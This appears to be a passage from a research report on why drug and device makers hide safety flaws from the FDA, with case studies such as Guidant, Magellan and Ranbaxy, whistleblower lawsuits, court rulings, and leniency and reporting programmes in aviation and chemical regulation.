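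Other changes at the end of exclusivity could affect the results. A firm that loses most of its sales may cut its safety staff, which would delay its reports for reasons unrelated to honesty. Firms also know in advance when exclusivity will end, so they might hold back bad news until then, and a cluster of disclosures just after that date would suggest that they had. The withdrawal of a competing drug would be harder to predict and would strengthen the remaining firms' positions, but Kao notes that withdrawals are too rare to study easily.

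For devices, researchers could combine the dates in MAUDE with data on market share. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports between 2019 and 2022, but this doesn't show whether market power made the reports late, since large firms file more reports of every kind. It would be better to compare products made by the same firm. For example, one complaints department might handle both a pacemaker with few competitors and an infusion pump with many. If reports on the pacemaker were consistently later, the firm's general competence could not easily explain the gap. Researchers would still have to allow for the possibility that pacemaker failures take longer to investigate.

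A new study of drugs should also include products with a single seller, which the study of recall timing and short-term pressure left out.

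## What do proven concealment and whistleblower cases show?

Court files can reveal motives that the FDA's databases don't record, because a firm that pleads guilty usually has to admit what it knew and when. The table compares five American cases, the first three of which ended in guilty pleas. No court convicted AveXis or Philips Respironics of hiding anything, and the case against Philips rests partly on allegations.

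| Firm and product | Permission to sell | When the firm knew | When it told the FDA | How the matter came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endovascular Technologies, Ancure stent-graft | Premarket approval, September 1999 | As the failures happened, 1999 to 2001 | March 2001 | Seven employees wrote to the FDA anonymously |
| Guidant, Prizm 2 and Renewal defibrillators | Premarket approval, August 2000 and late 2002 | 2002 (Prizm 2); July 2004 at the latest (Renewal) | May and June 2005 | A newspaper reporter contacted the firm |
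| Magellan Diagnostics, LeadCare lead tests | 510(k) clearance | June 2013 (Ultra); autumn 2013 (LeadCare II) | April 2015 (Ultra); November 2016 (LeadCare II) | Customers complained, and a consultant threatened to tell the FDA |
| AveXis (Novartis), Zolgensma gene therapy | Drug approval, May 2019 | March 2019 | June 2019 | The firm investigated an internal allegation, then reported it |
| Philips Respironics, breathing machines | 510(k) clearance | 2015, according to FDA inspectors | A few reports before 2021; recall in June 2021 | The firm announced a recall |

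### A stent-graft and two defibrillators

Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a fabric tube called Ancure that surgeons threaded through an artery to reinforce a weakened aorta. In June 2003 the firm pleaded guilty to ten felonies. According to the Justice Department (2003), it had sold 7,632 devices and sent the FDA 172 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but had failed to send another 2,628. The missing reports covered 12 deaths and 57 emergencies in which surgeons had to switch to a more invasive operation.

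The firm knew about the failures. As a condition of approval, the FDA had required a sales representative to attend every operation, and staff tabulated the failures and sent them to company officials. When a device got stuck, representatives told surgeons to break its handle and pull the parts out one by one, a method nobody had tested. This let the patient avoid open surgery and the firm avoid a report to the FDA. After a patient died in one such case, a group of employees concluded that the FDA had to be told, but the firm still did not tell it.

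An FDA inspector nearly discovered the problem in July 2000, when he asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction and the firm listed 55, though it knew of hundreds. That October, seven employees wrote to the agency. The FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office. An internal investigation then confirmed some of the employees' complaints, and in March 2001 the firm admitted that reports were missing and stopped selling the device.

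Fear of losing sales seems the best explanation. The FDA had approved a competing stent-graft, Medtronic's AneuRx, on the same day as Ancure, so surgeons could switch to it if they learned how often Ancure failed. The firm may also have feared losing its approval, since there was about one unreported event for every three devices sold. But when the FDA learned of these events, it let the firm bring Ancure back with new warnings and instructions. The device was off the market for five months, according to CBS News' *Medical Firm Hid Surgery Flaws*.

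Guidant itself sent the FDA a false report in August 2003, two months after its subsidiary's plea. The report concerned the Prizm 2, an implanted defibrillator that shocks the heart back into rhythm. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) describes what Guidant later admitted. In 2002 it discovered that the device could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock, and that November it added an insulating sleeve to prevent this. It told the FDA that the change didn't affect the device's performance. A maker needs the FDA's permission before it makes a change that affects safety, so this claim let Guidant avoid a review. It also avoided drawing attention to the thousands of unmodified devices already in patients.

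A second model, the Renewal, had a similar flaw. In July 2004 Guidant learned that a doctor in Spain had seen a warning on his screen, checked the wires to the patient's heart, found nothing wrong and sent the man home. The patient died about a week later when the device failed. Guidant stopped shipping the Renewal in August but went on marketing the devices that had already left the factory. In March 2005 it sent doctors new instructions for responding to the warning, without mentioning the flaw or the death. The law required Guidant to send the instructions to the FDA too, but it didn't.

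By then Guidant knew of twelve short circuits in the Renewal and had reported each one to the FDA in a separate document. The agency knew about the individual events but not the firm's explanation of them. A study of late or missing reports would find nothing wrong with those twelve, so such studies can miss a serious form of concealment.

At sentencing, prosecutors described Guidant's strategy as reducing the danger to patients without raising concerns at the FDA. Sales representatives were to tell doctors that "nothing was broken", according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. A 21-year-old patient died when his Prizm 2 defibrillator short-circuited, and his two cardiologists took the story to The New York Times. In a later civil case, the government alleged that Guidant did not fully disclose the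 problem until a Times reporter contacted the company.

Guidant also had a takeover to protect. In December 2004, five months after Guidant learned of the death in Spain, Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy the company for $25.4 billion. After the recalls, Johnson & Johnson cut its offer to $21.5 billion. Sales and the takeover explain the silence better than fear of losing the approvals does, because Guidant already had a corrected version of the Prizm 2. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation, although thousands of patients did sue.

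### A lead test with a known fault

Magellan's case is the clearest evidence that a firm hid a flaw to get permission to sell. Magellan made machines that measure lead in blood, mostly in children. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Magellan accepted a detailed account of what it had done. The agreement let the firm avoid trial on fraud charges if it met certain conditions.

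In January 2013 the FDA was reviewing Magellan's new model, LeadCare Ultra, and asked for tests at different temperatures and humidities. An employee ran them in June. Blood tested soon after it was mixed with a reagent gave readings that were consistently too low, but the readings rose if the mixture stood for a day. Magellan sent the FDA a different study, which checked the machine's voltages and contained no lead measurements. The FDA cleared the device in August.

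Magellan then delayed the launch and spent several months studying the fault. According to one internal summary, telling users to wait before testing would mean resubmitting data to the FDA. The firm launched the product in December 2013 without that instruction. Executives ordered that the main accuracy study for a third model, LeadCare Plus, not test blood immediately after mixing, because they expected it to fail.

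The older LeadCare II accounted for most of Magellan's revenue and more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States. Tests in October and November 2013 found the fault in it too, and Magellan stopped investigating the fault. In 2015 the chief executive, Amy Winslow, told an employee to leave LeadCare II out of a study so that the firm could keep "plausible deniability". Magellan was avoiding knowledge that it would have had to report.

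Customers discovered the fault in Magellan's Ultra in August 2014. Magellan told them it was surprised, and in November it advised them to wait 24 hours before testing. It didn't tell the FDA until an outside statistician found that immediate tests gave results averaging 53% below the true value and said he would inform the agency if the firm didn't. With errors that large, a child who needed emergency treatment could appear to need much less treatment.

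Magellan reported the flaw to the FDA in April 2015, but it called the risk low and falsely claimed that new data had prompted the filing. The FDA's *Cover Page for April 2015 MDR* states that the agency was then receiving between 800,000 and 1,000,000 device reports a year. The FDA did not respond to Magellan's report, which technically disclosed the flaw but was worded in a way that gave officials little reason to look at it closely.

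In March 2016 a larger firm, Meridian, bought Magellan for $66 million, over $15 million more than the next best offer. Winslow received a bonus of about $2 million, and the chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, received about $448,000. Meridian knew about Ultra's fault but not that LeadCare II had it too. That November, Magellan sent the FDA a report about LeadCare II by post, although the rules required electronic filing, and the FDA didn't receive it until 2017.

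The firm's next application exposed the full problem. In March 2017 Magellan asked the FDA to clear a shorter waiting time for Ultra and Plus. Reviewers urgently asked about the fault and when the firm had discovered it, and Magellan falsely said late 2014. In May the FDA warned the public not to use any of the machines on blood drawn from a vein. Inspectors found the 2013 studies the following month. They also found that Magellan had filed one report 201 days late and had never reported a complaint about eight patients, according to RAPS (2017), a society of regulatory specialists.

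Fear of failing or delaying the FDA's review would explain why Magellan hid the fault in Ultra in 2013. The sale of the company better explains its silence about LeadCare II, which the FDA had cleared years earlier. Both products had 510(k) clearances, the cheaper kind of FDA permission. A firm can evidently have a strong reason to protect a permission that cost it little if most of its revenue depends on the product.

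### Manipulated data and crumbling foam

Zolgensma is a one-time gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills many affected infants. The Swiss drug maker Novartis bought the therapy's developer, AveXis, for $8.7 billion in 2018. AveXis priced the therapy at $2.1 million. In March 2019 AveXis received an allegation that staff had manipulated results from tests in mice. The FDA approved the drug on May 24, and AveXis told the agency about the data five weeks later, on June 28.

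The FDA announced the problem in August 2019 and criticised the firm for withholding it. Officials said they would probably have delayed approving Zolgensma if they had known. But the false data concerned animal tests of different batches of the drug, and the agency still considered the evidence from patients convincing. It left the drug on the market, and in March 2020 Novartis announced that the FDA had closed the matter without a penalty.

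The timing is consistent with Novartis fearing that a report would delay approval. Zolgensma earned $160 million in its first full quarter on sale, so a delay of a few months could have been expensive. Novartis denied that the approval date influenced when it reported, and said it had waited for its own investigation to reach firm conclusions, which outsiders can't easily disprove. But it promised to tell the FDA about credible allegations of this kind within five business days in future, which suggests that it could have reported sooner.

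The Philips case concerns machines that help people breathe, mainly at night. Many contained a noise-reducing polyurethane foam that could break down and release particles or gases into the air patients inhaled. In April 2021 Philips told investors it had set aside €250 million for the problem, and in June it recalled millions of machines.

After an inspection in 2021, FDA officials wrote that Philips had known about degrading foam since at least 2015. They listed 14 occasions between 2016 and early 2021 when it had received or produced evidence of the problem. These are inspectors' observations, which the FDA doesn't treat as final findings. The agency's figures on reports, which are firmer, show that Philips filed 30 about the foam in the decade before April 2021. By late 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 from Philips and others, including 561 that mentioned a death. The recall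 prompted many of these, and a report doesn't establish that the foam harmed anyone.

Whether Philips deliberately hid the flaw is disputed. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that it had held back more than 3,700 complaints before the recall. Philips said it had assessed complaints individually and had later filed reports out of caution. It also says further testing found the foam unlikely to cause appreciable harm in most machines. If the allegations are right, Philips most likely acted to avoid the cost of a recall and the loss of sales. The clearances themselves gave it little protection against competitors.

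### What the firms paid

None of the five firms lost its approval for hiding something. The next table compares what they paid with a rough measure of what was at stake.

| Firm | Penalty or settlement | For comparison | What happened to the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endovascular | $92.4 million | About $12,100 for each device sold | Survived; Guidant dropped the product in 2003 |
| Guidant | $296 million criminal, $30 million civil | About $16,200 for each US patient who may have received an affected device | Survived |
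| Magellan | $42 million | 64% of the price Meridian paid for the company | Clearance survived |
| AveXis | None | Sales of $361 million in 2019 and $920 million in 2020 | Survived |
| Philips | No criminal fine; about $1.6 billion to settle with users | About 8% of the whole group's sales in 2023 | Clearances survived, but a court order in 2024 restricted new US sales |

Stent-grafts cost hospitals roughly $10,000 at the time, so Endovascular probably paid more than it had earned from the devices. Defibrillators cost about $25,000, so Guidant paid well over half of its revenue from the affected ones. These penalties are severe for a single product but look smaller relative to the value of the firm. Guidant's criminal penalty was then the largest ever for a device maker under the main US drug and device law, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads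 Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety*. Boston Scientific had bought Guidant for $27 billion in 2006, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Judge rejects controversial Guidant plea agreement*, so the penalty was about 1% of the purchase price.

The penalties also fell largely on people who had not hidden anything. Boston Scientific's shareholders paid for Guidant's conduct, and Magellan's fine came eight years after its previous owners had sold the company. In April 2010, Judge Donovan Frank rejected the first plea agreement in the Guidant case, partly because it included no probation. Prosecutors had argued that supervising Guidant would be meaningless because by then it existed only on paper. Frank disagreed and eventually imposed three years of probation. But he also ruled that the patients were not entitled to compensation as victims of the two crimes, because no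 evidence suggested that the false report or the missing notification had itself injured anyone.

Individuals were rarely punished heavily. Three Magellan executives pleaded guilty to felonies with maximum sentences of three to five years in prison, but none went to prison. The Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and* gives Winslow's sentence as a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, which is half of one percent of her bonus from the sale. Maleknia received nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. The quality director, Reba Daoust, who hadn't received either of the two large bonuses, received six months of home detention and a $600 fine. A felony conviction is a serious punishment in other ways, but a manager who expected these sentences would have had little financial reason to disclose the flaw before the sale.

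A large penalty doesn't always improve later reporting either. Guidant made a false report in August 2003, just after its subsidiary paid $92.4 million. At Magellan, FDA inspectors found new violations in August 2025, while the firm was still making LeadCare II. The FDA's warning letter, *Meridian Bioscience, Inc* (2025), says Magellan wrote to customers about wrongly labelled test kits on May 8, 2024 but didn't report the correction. The firm's lawyers signed the agreement with prosecutors 13 days later. Magellan had also never reported a child's false negative result from October 2023. The letter contains no accusation of concealment, and since Magellan had told its customers about the labels, poor systems are a more likely cause than secrecy.

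### How an insider can sue

Employees exposed Endovascular's missing reports by writing to the FDA. American law also offers them money. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, a firm that has cheated the government out of money. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. It works as follows:

1. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret. The firm and the public don't learn of it while the Justice Department investigates, which often takes years.
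2. The department decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone.
3. A firm that loses pays up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
4. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government joined the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't.

A whistleblower who shows that a firm hid a flaw from the FDA must also connect it to a government payment, such as one from Medicare, because hiding the flaw isn't by itself a false claim. In one early case, dentists complained to Dentsply, a maker of dental products, that teeth treated with one of its cements had cracked, but Dentsply filed no reports with the FDA. The FDA notes that Dentsply had sold the cement to the military and to veterans' hospitals under contracts that required it to obey FDA rules, and that it paid $600,000 in 2003 to settle a *qui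 tam* case.

The person who sues does not have to be an employee. James Allen, who brought the civil case against Guidant, was a patient with one of the defective defibrillators. He received $2.25 million, or 7.5%, of the $30 million settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million for Guidant's Sale*. His share may have been low because the law allows a smaller share when a suit relies mainly on information that is already public, and much of the Guidant story was public by 2011.

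### Ranbaxy

The best-known drug case of this kind began at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, which sold generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a director there, was told by his boss to check the data behind the firm's approvals. His team found that Ranbaxy had invented or altered test results for more than 200 products. His boss presented the findings to members of the board and soon left the company. Thakur resigned in 2005.

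In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. He filed a *qui tam* suit in 2007. In 2008 the FDA stopped imports of about 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian factories, and in 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of them. In May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first message, a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the firm agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million, 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

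Ranbaxy's guilty plea covered conduct after approval as well as before. The company admitted giving the FDA false dates for shelf-life tests of its drugs. It also learned in mid-2007 that batches of the epilepsy drug gabapentin were failing such tests but didn't tell the FDA until October.

Approvals gave Ranbaxy an unusually clear reason to lie. The first generic maker to challenge a brand-name drug's patents can win 180 days in which the FDA may not approve most other generic copies, which makes speed worth far more than if every generic firm could start selling on the same day. In November 2011, during the investigation, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, to be made at an American plant. The drug earned about $600 million in its first six months, according to the journalist Katherine Eban, more than the firm's entire penalty. But three years later, the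 FDA cancelled its preliminary approvals of Ranbaxy's copies of the heartburn drug Nexium and the antiviral Valcyte, and the firm lost its exclusive period for both.

### What happens to the people who report

Thakur's reward was exceptionally large. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had brought successful *qui tam* cases against drug makers. They received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of about $3 million. Most felt that the money was small compared with the years they had spent on the case and the damage to their careers.

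Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the firms they sued. Eighteen of these insiders had first tried to solve the problem within the company, for example by complaining to a manager, and 18 said the company had pressured them afterwards. Thirteen of the 26 reported health problems caused by stress, and six described divorce or other serious family conflict. All said they had not joined the case for the chance of a reward, though people who have just received a large payment may not judge their own motives reliably.

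Most of the cases concerned illegal marketing or pricing, so the interviews provide little evidence about employees who discover a dangerous flaw. The interviews also leave out people who sued and lost, and people who considered speaking up but decided not to. Those groups presumably fared worse or expected to.

Financial rewards do seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the firm did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, industry regulators such as the FDA 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and *qui tam* suits are common, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in industries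 where such suits are rarely possible. Other differences between industries could account for part of this gap.

Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82% of the cases where they could identify the whistleblowing employee, the person was fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

### When the FDA leaves the approval in place

Two court decisions limit private lawsuits against firms that deceive the FDA. In Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001), patients said that screws in their spines had injured them, and that the maker had won clearance only because its consultant had lied about the screws' intended use. The Supreme Court ruled that patients can't sue under state law for fraud on the FDA. It reasoned that policing such fraud is the FDA's job, and that the agency has its own powers to investigate and punish it.

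The Court was also concerned that if state juries could decide later that a firm had told the FDA too little, firms might send the agency large amounts of information it neither needed nor wanted. Magellan's April 2015 report suggests that this concern is reasonable, since one misleading report among nearly a million attracted no attention. But the ruling also removed a penalty for firms that tell the FDA too little, and it is one reason the federal appeals courts are divided over claims about missing reports.

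The second decision, D'Agostino v. ev3 (2016), concerned the False Claims Act. Jeffrey D'Agostino, a former sales representative, alleged that the device maker ev3 had misled the FDA to win approval for Onyx, a liquid that doctors inject to block abnormal blood vessels in the brain. A federal appeals court in Boston upheld the dismissal of his suit. The FDA had known of his allegations for years and had neither withdrawn the approval nor demanded a recall. The court concluded that he couldn't show the alleged lies had caused the government to pay for the device. It also feared that if such suits succeeded, a jury could in effect overrule the FDA and force an approved product off the market.

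The D'Agostino decision makes an approval more valuable to a firm that has deceived the regulator, because the firm can cite the FDA's choice to leave the approval in place as a defence. The FDA may have good reasons for that choice that have nothing to do with whether the firm lied. Zolgensma, for example, stayed on sale because it helped very sick infants. Under the reasoning in D'Agostino, the fact that it stayed on sale would have made it hard to sue AveXis over its manipulated data.

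An appeals court in San Francisco disagreed in 2017, when it revived a suit alleging that Gilead had lied to the FDA about where it obtained ingredients for its HIV drugs. The judges warned against reading too much into the FDA's decision to leave the approvals in place. The Justice Department later said it would ask for the case to be dismissed, in part to spare the FDA from burdensome demands for documents. A whistleblower can therefore lose even after a favorable ruling if the government opposes the case. Despite D'Agostino and the Gilead case, the government can still prosecute a firm that hides a flaw after approval, as it prosecuted Guidant.

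### How likely is exposure?

The cases provide some evidence about the chance that a hidden flaw is exposed and the share of an approval's value that exposure destroys. These are the two most important unknowns in the rule for when a firm gains from hiding a flaw.

Routine FDA supervision didn't uncover the flaw in any of the five cases. The FDA's inspector at Endovascular received a false list, and the agency had reports from Guidant and Magellan but didn't recognise what they meant. The flaws came out through employees, customers, doctors, a consultant and a journalist. A firm can't easily control all of these people, especially when doctors see a flaw injure their patients. Side effects that doctors can't easily trace to a drug are less likely to come out this way.

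The best general estimate of the chance of exposure comes from financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors. These auditors had strong reasons to search the clients' books carefully. Suppose, hypothetically, that frauds came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest beforehand, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the frauds. The real data gave the same fraction, about one in three, which is an upper limit because the new auditors probably missed some frauds too. This figure is only a rough guide for hidden product flaws, which may be easier or harder to detect than false accounts.

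The loss from exposure is hard to measure because the flaw and the cover-up usually become public together. Johnson & Johnson cut its offer for Guidant by $3.9 billion, 13 times the criminal penalty. But Guidant would have had to recall the defibrillators even if it had reported the flaw promptly, and that recall would also have lowered its price. Only the extra loss caused by the cover-up discourages a firm from hiding a flaw. For Endovascular, that extra loss was large relative to the product, but Guidant expected the case to have no material effect on its operations. BioWorld, a trade news service, reported that Guidant dropped Ancure about a week after announcing the settlement.

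Successful concealment never reaches a court, so we can't estimate from the known cases how common it is. Those cases probably overrepresent firms that hid obvious failures, wrote incriminating emails or treated their employees badly. We also can't use them to determine whether firms with valuable approvals hide more flaws. Suppose that 100 firms with valuable approvals and 100 with less valuable ones each find a serious flaw, and that 20 in each group hide it. If lawyers and journalists watch the valuable products more closely, they might expose 10 of the 20 in the first group but only 2 of the 20 in the second. Anyone relying on the court files would conclude that valuable approvals made firms five times as likely to hide a flaw, even though both groups hid flaws at the same rate.

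## Which rules have got firms to report flaws against their interest?

The flaws in Guidant's defibrillators and Magellan's lead tests came to light because doctors, customers and a consultant spoke up. A regulator can't count on that, but it can make reporting a flaw less damaging to the firm or make staying silent riskier. Rewards for whistleblowers, such as those under the False Claims Act, increase the risk of staying silent. Regulators of aircraft, chemicals and medicines have also tried leniency, amnesties and sources of information that firms don't control.

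### Why leniency can work

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explained what a regulator gains by reducing penalties for people who report themselves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the fine for a violation is $1 million and the regulator catches one violator in ten. A violator who stays silent pays $100,000 on average. If the regulator reduces the fine to $99,000 for anyone who confesses, violators do slightly better by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs them almost as much as before, so the offer hardly encourages violations. The regulator no longer has to search for those who confess, and they face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger one, which most people prefer.

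The offer works only if the regulator keeps looking for violators who stay silent, because otherwise firms would have little reason to pay $99,000 to confess. If the regulator charged only $5,000, more firms would confess, but they would have less reason to obey the rule in the first place.

In this example the fine is the only cost of confessing, but a firm that reports a flawed product also pays for a recall and loses sales. In the earlier illustration, the firm with the $1 billion approval would lose $120 million by disclosing and an average of $100 million by hiding. It already pays no fine for disclosing, so leniency cannot reduce the $120 million. Leniency can do more for a firm that has already missed the deadline, because that firm would otherwise face a penalty for lateness on top of the cost of the flaw. We therefore expect leniency to work best on flaws that firms have already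 hidden past the deadline and on violations that are cheap to fix.

### Aviation's reporting programmes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

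The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, responded by paying for a reporting system. It asked NASA to run the system, expecting that this would protect the identity of people who reported and so bring in more information. The United States now has three main reporting programmes.

| Programme | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
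| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mostly pilots, also cabin crew, controllers and mechanics | NASA, which removes all names | No fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline employees | A committee from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union | Protection from legal and disciplinary action |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines | The FAA | No civil penalty |

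According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the protection covers people who report to NASA only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no proven violation in the previous five years, and must send the report within 10 days of the event or of learning about it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and has sent more than 8,150 alerts to airports, the FAA and others who can fix a hazard. Some of the growth comes from more flights, online forms and automatic transfers from airlines' own programmes, but people clearly file reports with the system that they have no duty to make.

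A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that the controllers' radar has probably recorded it, and reporting the mistake to NASA takes little effort and can protect the pilot from a penalty. Fewer people see a maintenance mistake, so mechanics have less reason to report one. They filed 260 of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026, about 3%.

The employee programme covered 62 of the 94 large American airlines by January 2011, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). The benefit airlines mentioned most often was safety data they could not otherwise obtain. The most common reason airlines gave for not joining was that they were too small or lacked the resources.

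Denmark provides the best evidence that publicity discourages reports. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal their contents. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. Flight reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

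The law changed three things at once, so the rise doesn't show which of them mattered. The earlier fall is more informative because it followed a loss of confidentiality alone. It fits Cho and colleagues' model of carmakers, which predicts that confidential investigations would lead to more reports. Prosecution seems to reduce reporting too. The journalist Julian Moxon wrote that air traffic controllers filed 50% fewer reports after Dutch prosecutors took three of them to court over a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, even though the court didn't punish the three.

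### How airlines have abused leniency

In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked to bring the accident into the employee reporting programme, and its committee agreed. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) objected that the programme exists to reveal what investigators wouldn't otherwise learn, and that investigators examine every fatal accident anyway. The auditors couldn't find out how many other accidents had been accepted into the programme, because the FAA had no national data and the airlines kept the reports confidential, which encourages reporting but can also hide misuse.

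GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) reported limited progress in the first years of the programme that offered airlines themselves leniency for voluntary disclosure. The worst known abuse of the programme came later, at Southwest. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. The programme required it to stop the violation immediately, but it kept flying the aircraft for several days, and an FAA supervisor allowed this. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest eventually paid a $7.5 million penalty.

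By 2014, 98% of large airlines had used the programme, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014) found that the FAA often didn't check whether airlines had fixed the problems they disclosed. Inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up for 77 of 110 disclosures. One airline repeatedly disclosed flights with too few flight attendants. A new inspector accepted three of these disclosures before noticing that the FAA had already accepted nine. After missing a battery inspection, another airline promised to change its maintenance software but didn't, and it missed another one.

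Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies that an airline has little reason to prevent a violation it can repeatedly disclose without penalty. The FAA has nevertheless become more lenient. Since October 2015, it has taken no administrative action, such as sending a warning letter, over employee reports that a committee accepts. It also no longer requires such action when an airline discloses a violation.

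### The 1991 chemical amnesty

Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. By 1991 the EPA believed that many relevant studies were still in company files. Companies complained that the penalties, then up to $25,000 a day for each violation, discouraged them from looking. The EPA offered a one-time deal, which it set out in the *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991):

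- A company searched its files and submitted every study it should already have reported.
- It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million.
- It owed no further civil penalty for reporting those studies late.
- Any reportable study that it still held back remained subject to the full penalties.

The EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not take part. It later gave participants until February 1992 to finish, and EPA (1991) urged them to send in studies as they found them.

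Most published counts exceed 10,000 studies. By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency received 25,222 initial risk notices of all kinds between January 1977 and December 2025. If each study counted as one notice, about two fifths of those notices came from this programme.

Companies had evidently often failed to report, but much of this may not have been deliberate. The EPA thought some companies were wrongly dismissing alarming animal studies after weighing them against other evidence, while some companies said the agency had changed its interpretation of the law. The terms also encouraged companies to send in studies they weren't sure they had to report. At $6,000 per study, a company reached the $1 million limit with its 167th study and could submit any others for free.

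The amnesty shows that companies will report old unfavorable findings if the penalty is low and known in advance. It doesn't show whether approvals make firms secretive, because many of the chemicals had been on sale before 1977 and had never needed approval.

DuPont's later case shows how much a company could pay for not reporting a risk. The EPA alleged that in 1981 the company had found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in the blood of a worker's baby and had not reported this evidence that PFOA could cross the placenta. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, obtained internal company documents through a lawsuit and sent them to the EPA in 2001. In December 2005, without admitting that it broke the law, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (Nakayama 2005, *Consent Agreement and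 Proposed Final Order*).

A company that had reported such a finding under the amnesty would have owed $15,000 for it. DuPont's penalty was nearly 700 times that, though it covered several alleged violations. But the journalist Nathaniel Rich calculated that the whole settlement came to less than 2% of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. A company that expected to earn so much, and thought it was unlikely to be caught, might have stayed silent even if it had foreseen the penalty.

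Getting companies to send reports doesn't guarantee that officials will read them. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 risk notices from companies. It sent more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency.

### Finding flaws without the firm's help

A regulator can also collect evidence that the firm doesn't control. Doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA, but few do, and a single doctor rarely sees enough cases to recognise a pattern that health records can reveal. In 2004 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million members of the health plan Kaiser Permanente. Without needing data or permission from Merck, which made Vioxx, they found that patients taking the drug had more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths than those taking its rival Celebrex.

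In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could do this routinely. The result, Sentinel, works as follows:

1. The FDA chooses a drug and a possible harm, and its researchers write a program to look for a connection.
2. Insurers and health systems run the program on their own records, which never leave their computers.
3. They send back summary results, without patients' names.
4. The FDA combines the results and decides whether to change a label, order a study or do nothing.

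Sentinel researchers have confirmed some dangers. They found that RotaTeq, a vaccine against a stomach virus, caused about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants given a first dose, and the FDA updated the label in 2013. A trial would have to be very large to detect a risk that small.

Findings from Sentinel have also reassured the FDA about alarming reports, though not always conclusively. After doctors reported many serious bleeds in patients taking the new blood thinner Pradaxa, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel in 2012 and found that bleeding was no more common than with the older drug warfarin. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients found more stomach and intestinal bleeding with Pradaxa, but fewer strokes and deaths.

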